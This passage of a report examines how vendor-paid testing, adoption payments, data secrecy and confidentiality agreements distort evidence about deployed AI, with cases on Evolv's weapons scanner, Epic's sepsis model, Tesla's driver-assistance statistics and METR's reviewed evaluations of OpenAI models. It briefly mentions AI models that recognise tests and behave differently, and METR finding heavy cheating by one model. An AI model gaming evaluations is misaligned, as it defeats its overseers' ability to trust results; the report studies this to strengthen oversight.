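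Two later experiments found no clear evidence that disclosure lowered readers' trust. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) took 75 real industry-funded trials with favourable conclusions and showed 354 French family doctors one summary each. The summaries named the funder, named both the funder and the researchers' financial ties, or mentioned neither. Compared with no disclosure, naming the funder changed doctors' confidence by +0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% CI −0.6 to 1.0), and naming both changed it by −0.4 (−1.3 to 0.4). The team designed the study to detect only large effects, so it does not rule out a modest loss of confidence.

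*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar test with 395 Dutch psychiatrists and an invented antipsychotic drug. Average credibility was 4.64 out of 10 with an industry funding statement and 4.76 without one, a difference well within what chance could produce. Yet the psychiatrists strongly agreed that a drug company can influence a study's results, and those most suspicious of industry funding were no more likely than others to rate the study lower. The psychiatrists as a whole rated a summary as less credible when the new drug beat the standard one (4.29) than when it did not (5.10).

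Differences in design may explain why only the American doctors reacted to the funding. Those doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying the effect of funding disclosures, according to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the website of NEJM, which published the American study. Each also saw three summaries with different funding statements, which invited comparison. The French and Dutch doctors read a single summary without knowing what the researchers were testing, which is closer to how a busy doctor, or a hospital manager buying software, comes across a funding statement. The French doctors might also have assumed that industry had paid for any drug trial that named no funder, in which case the disclosure would have told them little.

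### How disclosure affects the person giving advice

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who discloses. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, using 147 students and six jars of coins, each worth between $10 and $30. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. Students acting as advisers examined each jar closely and knew this range. The guessers saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and earned more for an accurate guess.

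Some of the advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the guess was too high. For half of these, the guesser saw a bold note beneath the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid. The true average value of the jars was $18.16.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
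| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guesser's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

With disclosure, conflicted advisers raised their suggestions by another $4. The guessers discounted the advice more, but not by enough. Their estimates were about $3.35 below the advice without disclosure and $6.02 below it with disclosure, an extra discount of only about $2.70. Their errors grew, and their average earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 per round, though the difference in earnings was just short of statistical significance.

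Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected guessers to discount the advice and wanted to compensate. Advisers may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which the researchers call "moral licensing".

The guessers' behaviour is less surprising given research on anchoring, the tendency of a number to pull people's estimates towards it even when they know it is unreliable. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The warnings made no significant difference.

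A flaw in the coin experiment complicates the results for guessers, because most people underestimated the jars and inflated advice sometimes moved them closer to the truth. The average guess with disclosure was almost exactly the true average, and the errors were larger partly because the guesses were more scattered. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses from photographs and detailed descriptions. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, while conflicted advisers suggested $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. Guessers discounted the disclosed advice significantly this time, but Cain reports that disclosure had similar effects on earnings.

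### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have replicated the effect on advisers more successfully than the harm to the people they advise. FORRT's record of replications lists one direct replication of *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, a follow-up paper by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011). It classes that replication, by Sunita Sah in 2019, as successful. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict. But Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made the people they advised less accurate, and noted that the original study had not found much either.

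Experiments with different designs have found different effects of disclosure on advisers. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure, and that advisers did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosing. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, again used coin jars but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. However, Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, list three studies in which disclosure improved the advice.

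Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure helped in those three studies because lying was unrealistically easy to identify. In one of them, by Koch and Schmidt, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and feedback often revealed that they had gone outside it. In another, by Church and Kuang, a client who chose to punish bad advice could be certain the penalty would fall on a guilty adviser. In the coin experiment, the range was wide enough that bad advice could have been an honest mistake. Cain and Banker think this situation is closer to medicine, where a doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely believe in the drug.

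Cain is defending his own earlier work here, but the explanation fits the studies' designs. Researchers could test it by varying how easily clients can catch a bad adviser. So far, the evidence supports only the conclusion that disclosure sometimes makes advice worse and is more likely to help when someone can check the advice afterwards.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

The auditors in Gujarat had incentives similar to those of a testing firm that an AI vendor chooses, pays and may hire again. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI evaluators may not falsify results as often as these auditors did. But the trial shows that certificates, rotation and the threat of losing a licence can all fail when the client controls the payment and nobody checks the readings.

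The Gujarat experiment also shows that the trust audits attract can be misplaced. Brundage and colleagues cite research from several industries showing that people find a company's claims more credible after an audit, and polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to self-assessment by AI companies. This credibility is useful only if the audit is accurate, and in Gujarat outside firms had signed all the false reports.

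Re-checks are harder to transfer to AI. The colleges could return to the same pipe or chimney within days, use the same instruments and compare the result with a numerical limit. Some AI claims are almost as easy to test. In the earlier X-ray example, suppose an evaluator reports 76 per cent sensitivity at a hospital where the true figure is 60 per cent. A re-check on 100 patients with the disease would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding 76 per cent or higher, so the exaggeration would nearly always be obvious.

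Rare failures are much harder to re-check. Suppose an evaluator reports that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, but the true rate is three in 10,000. A re-check of 1,000 conversations would find no dangerous advice about 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent if the report were correct. A clean re-check therefore does little to show which rate is right, and a useful one would need tens of thousands of conversations. Any software update between the two tests would make them even harder to compare.

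For other failures, two competent reviewers may read the same transcript and still disagree, for example about whether a reply to a distressed user was harmful. Paying evaluators to match a re-check would then reward them for predicting the second reviewer's opinion, which may be wrong. Pay for accuracy is better suited to outcomes that someone can establish independently, such as whether a patient had a fracture.

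Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, all doing standard measurements. An evaluator of an advanced AI system may need months to learn how the system works. For complex audits with high starting costs, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. The plants in Gujarat also knew when the auditors were coming and could have run their pollution controls harder on those days. An AI model that can recognise a test presents a similar problem, and changing how evaluators are paid would not solve it.

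The disclosure experiments are even less direct evidence about AI, since they concern drug trials, coin jars and house prices. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) is closer in subject. Its participants trusted the writer of an online comment more when the comment was labeled as human-written than when it was labeled as AI-written. The labels concerned authorship, not funding, so the result does not show how buyers would respond to a funding statement on an AI safety report.

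The experiments give no figure for how much a buyer should discount results that come with such a statement, but they offer more guidance on what else to ask for. Disclosure worked best when clients could discover that an adviser had misled them. A buyer of AI can discover that a claim is misleading only with access to the evidence behind it, such as the incident logs, the amount of use and the results from every site.

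## Paid testing, adoption payments and secret data in deployed AI

Disputes over three AI products (a weapons scanner, a hospital warning system and a driver-assistance system) show how control over tests, payments and data can distort evidence about deployed AI. They do not show how often this happens, because an arrangement that produced accurate evidence would have attracted little attention. These cases came to light because outsiders obtained records through freedom-of-information requests or, at one hospital, checked a vendor's accuracy figures against the hospital's own data. In each case, some of the trouble also came from ordinary error or honest disagreement about method, which a better contract would not have prevented.

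### Evolv: one test, two reports

The American company Evolv sells Evolv Express, a scanner that people walk through without emptying their pockets. Evolv says its AI can distinguish weapons from ordinary items such as keys and laptops. In October 2021, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested the scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. NCS4 gave it 2.84 out of 3 in a public report published in March 2022. An Evolv vice-president wrote that the result came from a "trusted, fully independent third party", and the chief executive cited the score on a call with investors.

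Neither party disclosed that Evolv had paid for the test. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* revealed the payment, drawing on more than 1,000 pages of documents. A draft service agreement named Evolv as the "sponsor" at a fixed price, which two people familiar with the costs put at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 lunches, listed at $10,000 each. IPVM, a research firm that covers security technology, is openly hostile to both organisations, and Evolv had earlier refused to let it test the scanner. But IPVM's main claims rest on e-mails and drafts, some of which it shared with the BBC.

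Evolv also largely decided what the test would measure. NCS4 sent the company a template for the scoring criteria in July 2021, and Evolv delivered the final version the day before the test. When an early draft looked short, the NCS4 director in charge suggested adding features that Evolv often showed in demonstrations. IPVM says the final criteria gave far more weight to details such as working LED lights than to detecting weapons.

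NCS4 wrote a second, private report with the full results. It had 52 pages, compared with 25 in the public report. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that NCS4 scored the scanner 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives. The scanner missed large knives in 10 of 24 walkthroughs (42 per cent). With so few walkthroughs, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 25 and 60 per cent, but even 25 per cent would contradict Evolv's claim to detect all weapons. The scanner did better with guns. According to NBC Chicago, it detected most of them but missed two very small handguns.

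An average can hide a poor score of this kind. For example, ten perfect scores and one score of 1.3 average about 2.85. A school that wants to keep out knives needs to know about the 1.3, because a perfect score for indicator lights doesn't make up for poor knife detection.

Evolv took part in at least 14 drafts of the report. In a version dated 19 January 2022, an employee used tracked changes to delete the score of 1.3 and the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". The public report also left out the evaluators' recommendation of "full transparency to potential customers". NCS4 did not accept every request. The day before publication, Evolv's head of marketing asked whether a score of 2.3 for the scanner's audible alerts could be deleted, but NCS4 kept it.

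### How Evolv and NCS4 replied

NCS4 said Evolv never edited the report directly and that tracked changes were only a way to collect feedback. It also said it had not altered individual ratings, and that the evaluators approved any changes to their comments. NCS4 did remove one rating that Evolv had called low, on the grounds that the evaluators had not seen enough of that feature. IPVM notes that NCS4's first draft had listed ratings of the feature from all three evaluators.

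NCS4 also said that its reports "are not research output or a validation of capabilities". That may fairly describe its programme, which lets vendors approve the criteria, but it contradicts Evolv, which had advertised the report as "third party validation".

Evolv did not dispute the private report's conclusions. It said that publishing them would give attackers a blueprint for getting past the scanner, and that customers could read the full report under an NDA. A list of the knives that the scanner misses would help attackers, but a vendor can withhold that list and still publish the overall miss rate, as BBC News did in its own report. The NDA also meant that parents or concertgoers could not see the evidence, even if the school or arena had read it.

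Evolv's marketing chief told IPVM that the company had never requested changes to the scores. That is hard to reconcile with her own request to delete the audible score and with a January spreadsheet in which Evolv called several scores "a bit low".

The arrangement affected which criteria counted towards the score and which results reached the public, though it is less clear that the money was responsible. NCS4 says that vendors actively participate in all its tests, so a free test on the same terms might also have produced two reports. The sponsorship did not cause the scanner to miss knives. Any such scanner has to trade missed weapons against false alarms, and the private report described performance at one sensitivity setting. The small number of walkthroughs was an ordinary weakness of a field test.

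### The federal case against Evolv

In October 2022, a student brought a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner at a school in Utica, New York, and stabbed another student. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, put the resulting false alarm rate at 50 per cent. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that the school has since replaced the system with ten metal detectors and is suing Evolv.

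The FTC sued Evolv in November 2024, alleging that the company had deceptively claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons and be more accurate than metal detectors. According to Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies*, the FTC also alleged that Evolv had altered the NCS4 report to remove negative findings. Evolv settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement forbids Evolv to misrepresent its scanners' accuracy or the results of any test, and it let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The terms the FTC announced do not stop Evolv from paying for tests or commenting on drafts.

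In February 2024, Evolv also said a UK government security agency was among the testers that had found its scanner highly effective. The BBC found that the agency does not do this kind of testing, and Evolv changed the wording to say that a British company had "tested and validated" the system. That company, Metrix NDT, said it had run tests but that it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system".

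New York City's 2024 subway trial provided some evidence from ordinary use. EFF, a digital rights group that opposed the scanners, reports that 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. If the knives were the only correct alarms, about nine in ten alarms were false. These figures don't measure how many weapons the scanners missed, because that would require searching people who set off no alarm. Evolv has continued to add customers, including 70 in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

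### Epic: payments for adopting algorithms

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use electronic health records from Epic Systems, whose software includes a model that predicts sepsis. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold.

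Epic rewarded hospitals for adopting such tools. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises a July 2021 investigation by the health news site STAT. Under an "honor roll" programme that began in 2017, hospitals could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for adopting Epic's predictive algorithms and making other technical upgrades. STAT found that Epic had paid some health systems up to $1 million. Glenn Cohen, a health law specialist at Harvard, objected that Epic could then advertise adoption rates that it had in effect paid for.

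Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and that the sepsis model was free. The programme required hospitals to have a model for early prediction of sepsis, but they could use another vendor's or build their own, which makes the payment less like a fee for choosing Epic. But a hospital that already uses Epic's records system would probably find Epic's free model the easiest way to qualify.

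### What an AUC of 0.63 means

In its fact sheet, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system. This was external validation, a test on data from places that had no part in building the model. The AUC was 0.63. In 100 random pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would rank the patient with sepsis higher about 63 times, compared with 76 to 83 times by Epic's figures.

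Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 (67 per cent) of the sepsis cases. Only 843 of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. The alerts did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Most of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures seems to come from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well partly by detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis, when a warning is of little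 use. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition, but thought that definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

### Epic's reply on thresholds and tuning

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Epic said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It argued that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases, while doctors and nurses on a ward would need a higher one. It also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

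Epic is right that the number of alerts depends on the threshold, but raising it to cut false alarms would have made the model miss more sepsis cases than the 67 per cent it already missed. The threshold also cannot explain the AUC of 0.63, because AUC covers every threshold. Hospitals could not easily retrain this version, which gave each input a fixed weight, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains.

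Epic's other defence was that the model improved care. It told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis deaths at Prisma Health had fallen by 22 per cent after it began using the model, and that deaths at Yale had fallen by 7 per cent. In September, Epic (2021) also cited an independent study that found faster antibiotic treatment and better outcomes. These improvements need not conflict with the Michigan result, since a mediocre model can still help if staff respond well to its alerts. But hospitals often change their training and procedures when they install a warning system, so without a comparison group, a fall in deaths does not show how much the model contributed.

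### Later tests of both versions

Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUC in outside studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A study of nine hospitals, described in IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. According to Michigan Medicine's account, the researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

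Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems.

| Version | Source of the figures | AUC |
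|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic's fact sheet | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| 1 | Michigan, 2021 | 0.63 |
| 1 | Four health systems, 2026 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| 2 | Epic's own tests at three sites | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| 2 | Four health systems, 2026 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

Epic's figures for the second version therefore held up well, and the new model beat the old one at all four health systems. The study also supports Epic's point about tuning. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the threshold at 14 and another at 37.

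The second version still produces many false alarms. At those thresholds, between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before one was available. These patients made up between 10 and 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The AUC fell to between 0.72 and 0.83 when the researchers assessed every score during a hospital stay instead of making one assessment per visit.

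By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, but more than 100 still used the first.

These sources contain no evidence that the payments changed Epic's accuracy figures. The gap at Michigan came from a dispute over definitions and from differences between hospitals, both of which could have arisen without payments. The payments may have helped the model spread before outsiders had tested it properly, which would make its popularity weak evidence of its quality. But Healthcare Innovation reports that the Michigan researchers attributed its spread to loose regulation and the ease of adding it to Epic's records. The hospitals had the records needed to check the model and could publish their findings, a freedom that US rules against gag clauses in health software help protect.

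### Tesla: the 40 per cent claim for Autosteer

The dispute over Tesla's Autosteer involved control of data rather than payment. Autosteer is the part of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane. After a fatal crash involving Autopilot in Florida in May 2016, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked Tesla for data. In January 2017, the agency announced that crashes severe enough to set off an airbag had become almost 40 per cent less frequent per mile after Tesla installed Autosteer in its cars. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, repeated the finding on Twitter the same day.

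NHTSA published none of the underlying data, not even the numbers of crashes and miles. Quality Control Systems, a small research company in Maryland, requested the data in February 2017 and sued when it got no answer. NHTSA refused, arguing that disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". It released the data in November 2018, after a court ruled against its position and nearly two years after the original claim. Quality Control Systems reports no outside funding for the lawsuit or the analysis, and no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors.

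Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) shows how NHTSA calculated a 39 per cent fall in the rate of airbag crashes after Autosteer was installed. NHTSA counted 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles before installation, or 1.33 per million miles, and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards, or 0.81 per million. But the data gave the exact mileage at installation for only 13 per cent of the cars.

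| What the data showed about installation | Cars | Crashes before | Miles counted before | Crashes after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact mileage | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| One reading some time before and one some time after | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only a reading some time after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
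| No reading, so NHTSA assumed the car came with Autosteer | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
| All cars, including 135 with other gaps in the data | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

Suppose a car's last odometer reading before Tesla installed Autosteer was 500 miles and its first reading afterwards was 9,500. NHTSA left out all 9,000 miles in between but still counted any crash the car had before installation. For the 14,260 cars with only a later reading, it counted 15 crashes before installation but no miles. Leaving out miles makes a crash rate look higher, and this mostly affected the rate before Autosteer.

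The missing miles could change the conclusion. The second row of the table is missing about 58 million. If half of them were driven before installation and half after, the overall fall in the crash rate would shrink from 39 to about 21 per cent. If all of them were driven before, the crash rate would have risen by about 17 per cent. Neither calculation includes the missing miles from the third row.

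### Why the 59 per cent increase is unreliable too

Among the 5,714 cars with exact mileage, the crash rate rose 59 per cent after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles. This calculation has no missing mileage data, but it isn't a reliable estimate of Autosteer's effect either.

The estimated increase rests on only 96 crashes. Allowing only for chance, the data are compatible with any increase from 4 to 143 per cent. The cars were also not a random sample, and nobody knows why Tesla had exact mileage for them and not for others.

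The data also left out cars that were scrapped before they could receive Autosteer. If some had been wrecked in crashes, the crash rate before installation would be too low and Autosteer would look worse than it was. Other features could have made it look better. Tesla introduced automatic emergency braking before Autosteer, so some of the earlier miles lacked a feature that nearly all the later miles had. The miles after installation also include driving with Autosteer switched off.

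Quality Control Systems Corp. also found that, in its statistical model, cars that had driven more miles were less likely to have had an airbag crash, the opposite of what would be expected. Crashed cars may have driven fewer miles because they were off the road for repairs, or the data may be wrong. The company said it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy. It also cited insurance research that found 13 per cent fewer collision claims with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

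NHTSA made the error in the 40 per cent figure. Secrecy did not cause the error, but it did prevent outsiders from finding it for almost two years. NHTSA had asked for the mileage at installation, and Tesla supplied readings from before and after installation, perhaps because its cars had recorded nothing more exact. Publishing only the totals would not have exposed the error, because only the records for individual cars showed the missing miles. Allowing for chance, the totals alone suggest a fall of between about 21 and 52 per cent, which looks convincing.

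By May 2018, NHTSA was describing its own assessment as "cursory". Tesla did not publicly object when the government released the data.

### The 2026 dispute over Full Self-Driving

Tesla now makes larger claims for Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable system that still requires a driver to supervise it. In 2025, its finance chief and its board chair said FSD was ten times safer than human drivers. For a May 2026 investigation, reprinted by Carrier Management (2026), Reuters examined the statistics with 11 traffic-safety researchers, ten of whom called them misleading marketing.

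The largest problem was that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag had deployed, but compared them with a national count of crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed away. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, used the same federal data to compare airbag crashes with airbag crashes. On that basis, the cars travelled about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, instead of ten times.

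Benedetti warned that this does not make FSD three times safer either, because other choices also favoured Tesla:

- The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, so more of the Teslas have modern safety features, which other manufacturers now sell too.
- Drivers use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer, and may switch it off when traffic gets difficult.
- Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within the previous five seconds. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes up to 30 seconds after the system was on.

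In November 2025, Tesla stopped including miles driven with the older Autopilot, which drivers use mainly on highways. It reduced its claim to seven times safer, or about 85 per cent fewer crashes, but kept the airbag comparison. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

Tesla showed similar figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, in slides that Reuters obtained through public-records requests (Stan, 2026, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*). The Dutch regulator approved FSD for supervised use in April 2026, after more than a year and a half of testing, according to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026). So the slides may have had little effect on its decision.

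### Redacted crash reports

American regulators collect reports of individual crashes. In June 2026, two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to NHTSA that Tesla was the only company that regularly redacted the details of these reports as confidential business information. They added that NHTSA does not require companies to report exposure data, such as how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). NHTSA has described its reporting scheme as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies.

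The senators also point out that Tesla relies on the car to transmit data about a crash. A crash that destroys the car's communications may therefore be missing from Tesla's statistics, and such crashes are likely to be among the worst. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that damage or poor mobile coverage can prevent it from recording some events.

The dispute continued in late 2026. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported in November that an investigation had identified three more fatal US crashes in which one of the systems was reportedly on. This does not show that the system caused the crashes, and redacted reports make the cause harder to determine. The same month, Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, argued that crashes were rising faster than miles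 driven. But it also reported that city driving had grown from 36 to 42 per cent of FSD miles in about a year. Cities have more crashes per mile, so the overall rate could rise even if the software were no worse.

The mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes came from Tesla's choice of method, whether careless or deliberate, and not from secrecy. Benedetti could correct it because Tesla had disclosed enough about how it made the comparison. He could not correct for road type or for drivers switching the system off, because Tesla keeps the underlying crash data secret. Waymo also has a commercial interest in looking safe, but it compares its driverless taxis with human drivers on similar roads in the same cities and publishes the results with outside researchers in peer-reviewed journals. Tesla could allow a similar check, but it publishes only summary figures and has asked early testers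 of FSD to sign agreements limiting what they disclose.

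## Early-access agreements

Early-access agreements cover two main groups: customers who want a product before its general release, and outside evaluators who test it for dangers.

Five common features of early-access agreements affect what everyone else learns about a system. The vendor chooses the participants, so it can favour careful users or sympathetic evaluators. A confidentiality clause limits what participants may say, and those who are unsure what it covers may say less than it allows. If the vendor reviews reports before publication, it can ask for changes or refuse permission to publish. The timetable limits how much participants can test, and they are likely to miss rare failures if it is short. Participants who hope to get the next system early have a reason not to annoy the vendor.

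### Tesla's Full Self-Driving testers

Tesla released an early version of FSD for city streets in October 2020 to a limited number of employees and customers. Claims Journal puts the first group of customers at about 2,000. They used the software on public roads, where its mistakes could also hurt people who had not agreed to take part.

In September 2021, Motherboard reported that customers testing Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software had signed an NDA. Tesla encouraged them to share their experiences but asked them to be selective, saying that some critics wanted the company to fail and would misrepresent what testers said. Tesla did have hostile critics, and a clip of one bad turn is little evidence of how often FSD makes mistakes. But selective sharing makes the public record less accurate. Suppose FSD makes a dangerous mistake on 5 per cent of drives, and testers post videos of 10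 per cent of their clean drives but only 2 per cent of the bad ones. About 1 per cent of the posted drives will then contain a dangerous mistake, so FSD will look about five times safer than it is, even though every video is genuine.

On 12 October 2021, NHTSA (2021) told Tesla that the agency relies on consumers' reports to find safety defects, so any agreement that might "prevent or dissuade" testers from reporting safety concerns to it was "unacceptable". NHTSA added that even limits on what testers could say in public made safety information harder to obtain. It ordered Tesla to hand over the agreements and state whether ordinary Autopilot owners had to accept similar terms. Tesla had to answer under oath by 1 November or face fines of up to $22,992 a day.

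After the Motherboard story, Elon Musk had already said that he did not know why Tesla required the NDA and that the company probably didn't need it. He confirmed in the week of NHTSA's letter that Tesla had dropped it, according to Claims Journal.

The letter does not show that any tester kept quiet about a danger. NHTSA was acting on reports about the agreements and had not yet seen them. It objected that a tester might reasonably read such terms as a reason not to contact the regulator, whatever Tesla intended. In a separate letter, NHTSA asked what criteria Tesla had used to admit more drivers to the programme. Those criteria affect how far the testers' experience applies to other drivers, since people chosen for their caution would probably catch more of the software's mistakes.

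### METR's reports on OpenAI's models

Evaluators of the most advanced AI models work under stricter terms. METR, a nonprofit, tests whether these models could become dangerous by acting on their own, for example by automating AI research. It lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three cover the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR takes no payment for this work, but developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it free access to their models.

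METR's reports on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026), carry almost the same notice. METR had signed an NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve each report. METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information rather than approve safety conclusions. It also says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone because of the review, and no other changes that it considered problematic.

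The notice also warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the reports as robust formal oversight.

An earlier report, on GPT-5, had also gone through OpenAI's review. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with the company. Sato said that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

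METR gives several reasons for accepting these terms. Developers can share more technical detail if they know it will stay confidential, and it is reasonable for them to check that a report doesn't accidentally reveal trade secrets. METR also wanted to try out methods of outside evaluation without first negotiating a formal oversight role. It remained free to publish anything that depended only on public information.

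These are good reasons for a trial, and the GPT-5.6 Sol report shows that unfavourable findings could get through the review. METR reported that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. But an informal understanding protects the evaluator only while the company honours it. Readers of an approved report also cannot tell whether the company blocked another, which is the problem in the earlier calculation about vetoed pilots. METR's public list would make it easier to notice a missing report on a major model, but not a conclusion missing from a published report.

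### What OpenAI's contracts allow

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces extracts from the company's agreements with outside testers. One extract lets testers use their work for research and publication if the use is not commercial, reveals nothing confidential, and has OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information includes unreleased models and unreleased versions of models, everything they produce, the tester's own findings, and the terms of the agreement. Results from an early version could therefore remain confidential after OpenAI releases the final one.

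Another extract, apparently from a different agreement, is less restrictive. Researchers may publish non-commercial work without approval if their results come from a publicly available version. Most other confidentiality duties end after two years, except those covering trade secrets.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, which is broader than the understanding METR describes. Accuracy checks can remove mistakes, but when a disputed fact concerns OpenAI's own systems, the evaluator may have no independent way to settle it.

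OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. That policy removes the most obvious reward for a favourable report, but an evaluator still needs the developer's permission to test the next model before release.

### Short timetables and unverified answers

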